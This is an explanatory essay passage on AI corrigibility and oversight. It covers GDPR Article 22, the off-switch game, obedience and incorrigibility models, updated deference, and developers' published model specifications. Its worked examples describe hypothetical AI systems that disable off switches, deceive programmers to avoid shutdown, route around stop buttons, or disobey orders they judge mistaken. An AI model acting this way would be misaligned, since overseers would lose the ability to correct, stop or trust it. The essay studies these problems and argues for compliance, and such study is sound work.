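The person affected may object too. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

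Suppose a bank's system refuses a woman a loan without any employee being involved. She can insist that a person look at her case and hear her objection, and she doesn't have to show first that the system made a mistake. But the bank doesn't have to agree with her, so an objection that should overturn the system's conclusion may still fail to get her the loan if the employee who hears it reasons badly.

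The word "solely" means a bank could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every refusal. European data protection authorities have advised that token involvement isn't enough, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

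If an overseer almost always follows the score, her employer could therefore have the same duties as if the decisions were fully automated. To avoid this, she has to consider each applicant's case and be willing to reach a different result, not just reject a few scores at random.

### Why a system might let itself be overruled

These laws assume that the system does what the overseer tells it to do. A system that reads scans cannot do otherwise. But an AI agent with access to a hospital's computers might be able to continue with a plan after someone objects, and its designers have to decide whether it should ever do so.

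*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, and it is considering an action whose value to her is uncertain. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose that a hospital's agent is considering moving all of tomorrow's appointments. There is a 0.6 probability that this would help, which is worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that it would do harm, which is worth −12. The agent's options have these expected values:

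- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2.
- Switch off: 0.
- Wait for an overseer who never makes a mistake: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human overseer is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the plan could turn out to be good or bad. This is because the overseer will allow a good plan and stop a bad one.

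A real overseer may make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4.8*e*, or 6 − 10.8*e*. This exceeds 1.2 as long as *e* is below 4.8/10.8, or about 44 per cent, so waiting is still worthwhile when her choices are only slightly better than chance.

The two kinds of mistake needn't be equally common. An overseer who never allows a bad plan could stop almost 80 per cent of the good ones before the agent would do better on its own. So an overseer who is much too cautious can still be worth obeying, at least when bad plans are this likely and this harmful.

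In this game, the overseer's decision is itself evidence about whether the plan is good. If she errs 20 per cent of the time and she stops the plan, the probability that it was good drops from 60 to 27 per cent, and going ahead would now be worth about −6. The agent should comply even if she gives no reason, because a fairly reliable person has objected. If her decisions had no connection with whether the plan was good, the agent would learn nothing about the plan from them and would have no reason to wait for them.

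The result depends on how uncertain the agent is. If it thinks the plan is 95 per cent likely to be good, acting at once is worth 8.9, and waiting is better only if the overseer errs less than about 6 per cent of the time. If it is certain the plan is good, any chance that the overseer errs is a reason to bypass her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches the same conclusion about the original model, where a robot that is too sure of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to let her switch it off.

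Sometimes we don't want a system to let the person using it switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Making every system extremely uncertain about what people want isn't a solution either, because such a system wouldn't be much use to them. In the researchers' simulations, uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

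In their main model of a fallible human, they also make the convenient assumption that she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This is plausible if she understands the stakes, but an overseer could be wrong about a complicated plan because its worst consequences are hard to see.

### The cost of obeying someone who makes mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examined the drawbacks of obedience. In its model, a human gives a robot a series of orders. She knows what she wants, but she sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. One kind of robot always obeys. Another estimates what she wants from all her orders so far, then takes the action that best fits that estimate.

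A robot that always obeys can do no better than the orders it receives. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it does better by sometimes disobeying. As it learns what the human wants, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are right. If 80 per cent of the human's orders are right, a robot that has fully learned what the human wants would obey those and do something better than the other 20 per cent.

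A robot eventually gains more by disobeying a less rational human, but it also takes longer to learn what she wants, because her orders are a less reliable guide. A robot that disobeys early may not have learned enough yet.

All this assumes that the robot has a correct model of what the human might want. If its model leaves out something she cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should and may do worse than one that always obeys. In a hospital, a robot whose model covers waiting times but not patients' fear of operations could treat a doctor's sensible order as a mistake. Including irrelevant considerations does less harm, since the robot becomes more obedient and can still do better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

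Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how badly a robot can behave when its model is faulty. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general approach behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns what a human wants and helps her get it. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. But in 10 per cent of cases a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign. In those cases the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human says.

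In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is disastrous, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of using the robot. The human gains at most 2 in any other case, so she would be better off without the robot.

Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help. The faulty robot still expects to gain from going ahead, and it treats her instruction as an occasional random mistake. But if the robot is programmed to shut down whenever she tells it to, she can order the safe action and then a shutdown. This gains 1 in the 90 per cent of cases where the robot works properly and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9.

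The forced shutdown works only if the robot can't avoid it. In another version, the faulty robot takes a route that never passes the switch, and the expected value is negative again. Carey argues that a shutdown command should depend on as little as possible, perhaps one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on the system's whole understanding of human values.

The overseer may also know something the system doesn't. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a system of this kind is sure to shut down when it should. They include that the human never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed, and that the system knows what the human has observed. The second condition fails in many of the cases where an overseer's objection is most useful, such as when she has seen a biopsy result that the system hasn't.

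### When the system has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a different problem. They were answering Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed the off-switch game, as Astral Codex Ten explains in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In that game, the robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a capable system would see that it could do better by learning what the human knows and then acting on its own.

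Suppose the hospital's agent could disable its off switch and study the overseer's past decisions to find out for certain whether the plan was good. If studying them reduced the value by 0.5, this option would be worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. Waiting for an overseer who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth only 4.92, so the agent would disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their model, in which the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information.

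This may not matter much if the agent learns what people want, but it could learn the wrong thing and become certain of it. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is uncertain only about the colour. It would listen carefully to what people said about colours, but an objection to the paperclips wouldn't stop it, because it has no doubts about them.

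Building a system to believe that it can never finish learning what people want would give it less reason to defer to them. It defers because it thinks human behaviour is a good guide to what is valuable, which means it can learn from that behaviour. If it could learn nothing from human behaviour, it would have no reason to let humans decide. But a system that expects to finish learning later may resist being switched off now, so that it can act on what it learns.

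*Updated deference is not a strong argument* disputes how much this counts against building uncertainty into AI systems, though it doesn't claim that the approach has no other serious problems. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano notes that uncertainty by itself doesn't keep a system correctable once it has taken in all the evidence, so designers still need a way of learning values that ends up with the right answer. Many researchers doubt that they can find one, and want systems to accept correction so that a mistake in learning values wouldn't be fatal. An argument for deference that works only if the system learns the right values doesn't help them.

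### Complying without agreeing

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to find a design in which a system accepts correction even if it doesn't expect the correction to be an improvement. They call a system corrigible if it does at least four things. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to report the fault. And it preserves their ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

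The obvious method is to reward the system for shutting down when someone presses a button, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose the system's normal work is worth 10, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone presses the button, and shutting down then earns a reward of *r*. The system could also spend effort deceiving its programmers, which reduces the value of its work to 9 but lowers the chance of a press to 10 per cent. On average, behaving normally is worth 5 + 0.5*r*, and deceiving them is worth 8.1 + 0.1*r*. If *r* is below 7.75, the system does better by deceiving them.

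A large reward has the opposite effect. If the same effort could raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent, it would be worth 0.9 + 0.9*r*, which is better than behaving normally when *r* is above 10.25. The system might then do something alarming to get itself switched off. A reward of exactly 10 makes the system indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to spend effort on changing the chance of a press.

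But indifference is fragile. Carey shows that the system will avoid the button if it can gain even slightly by doing so, for instance by using the button's parts for something else. Soares and colleagues didn't find a design that met all their requirements, and described the problem as wide open. They also rejected adding penalties for deception, since a system might then search for ways to influence its programmers that the penalties didn't cover. They wanted a system with no incentive to do so.

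The case for this kind of compliance is strong, although nobody has shown how to guarantee it. A faulty system may be as confident as a sound one and give equally fluent reasons for carrying on. If systems stop only when an argument changes their conclusion, those that most need stopping may carry on. The overseer may also be right but unable to prove it in time.

Obedient systems can entrench their overseers' mistakes, which is the usual objection to them. One of the two radiologists in the earlier example raised the number of mistakes from 50 to 90 by choosing the wrong reports to override, and a compliant system would let her do so every month. An overseer may also be malicious, or someone may have stolen her password.

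But a system that resists her is a poor remedy, because it would also resist when she was right. It would be better to let the override take effect. The system could record that it still classifies the nodule as malignant, and the hospital could have a second reader check every override of that kind. If nobody reads those records, though, the objection about entrenched mistakes is correct.

Complying with a stop also differs from carrying out an order. When a radiologist tells a system to withdraw its report, it can do so and add, "I have withdrawn the report, but I still read this image as malignant." If she tells it to report that the nodule is benign, it should decline to present that as its own reading. She can sign a "benign" report herself. If the system falsely reported that it agreed with her, it would hide a disagreement that a second reader needs to see.

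Stopping an AI system can cause harm if, for example, it controls a ventilator. Article 14 therefore requires a halt "in a safe state". Before installing such a system, a hospital needs to decide what that state is and who takes over.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents that describe how their models should behave when someone disagrees with them. Anthropic published the constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec several times in 2025.

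Anthropic's constitution separates compliance from belief much as the scan example does. Claude doesn't have to defer to Anthropic, or to anyone else it works for, about what is true or good. It may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers sufficiently wrong, as a conscientious objector would. But it must not resist legitimate correction by lying, sabotaging work, copying itself elsewhere, or trying to avoid shutdown or retraining.

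Anthropic also wants this commitment to hold whether or not Claude doubts its own judgement. This is a direct response to the weakness in the off-switch game, where the robot has no reason to defer once it is certain. Anthropic accepts that the rule would sometimes make Claude comply when resisting would have been better, but considers the rule worthwhile as long as nobody can reliably check an AI system's values and judgement.

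OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a ranking of instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the businesses that build on its models, then the user's. In the late 2025 version, a model shouldn't change its position just to agree with a user. It may politely push back, but should respect the user's final decision where the rules allow. It must refuse some requests no matter who makes them. The Model Spec also forbids a model from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of its own.

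In the radiologist's case, the two documents seem to recommend nearly the same behaviour. The system should tell her that it still thinks the nodule is malignant, give its reasons, and leave the decision to her. The documents differ more in how they justify accepting correction. Anthropic argues at length for a priority on safety that it hopes Claude will share, while OpenAI mostly limits the goals a model may pursue.

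Both documents describe what the developers want, but models don't always behave that way, as the experiments on sycophancy and stubbornness show. Neither document specifies who the overseer is. In a hospital, she may be an ordinary user whose instructions rank below those of the software supplier. If the supplier's instructions told the model to defend its reports, the model could give her objection less weight than she expects. The hospital should ask the supplier what the instructions are and make sure that she can withdraw a report without going through the model.
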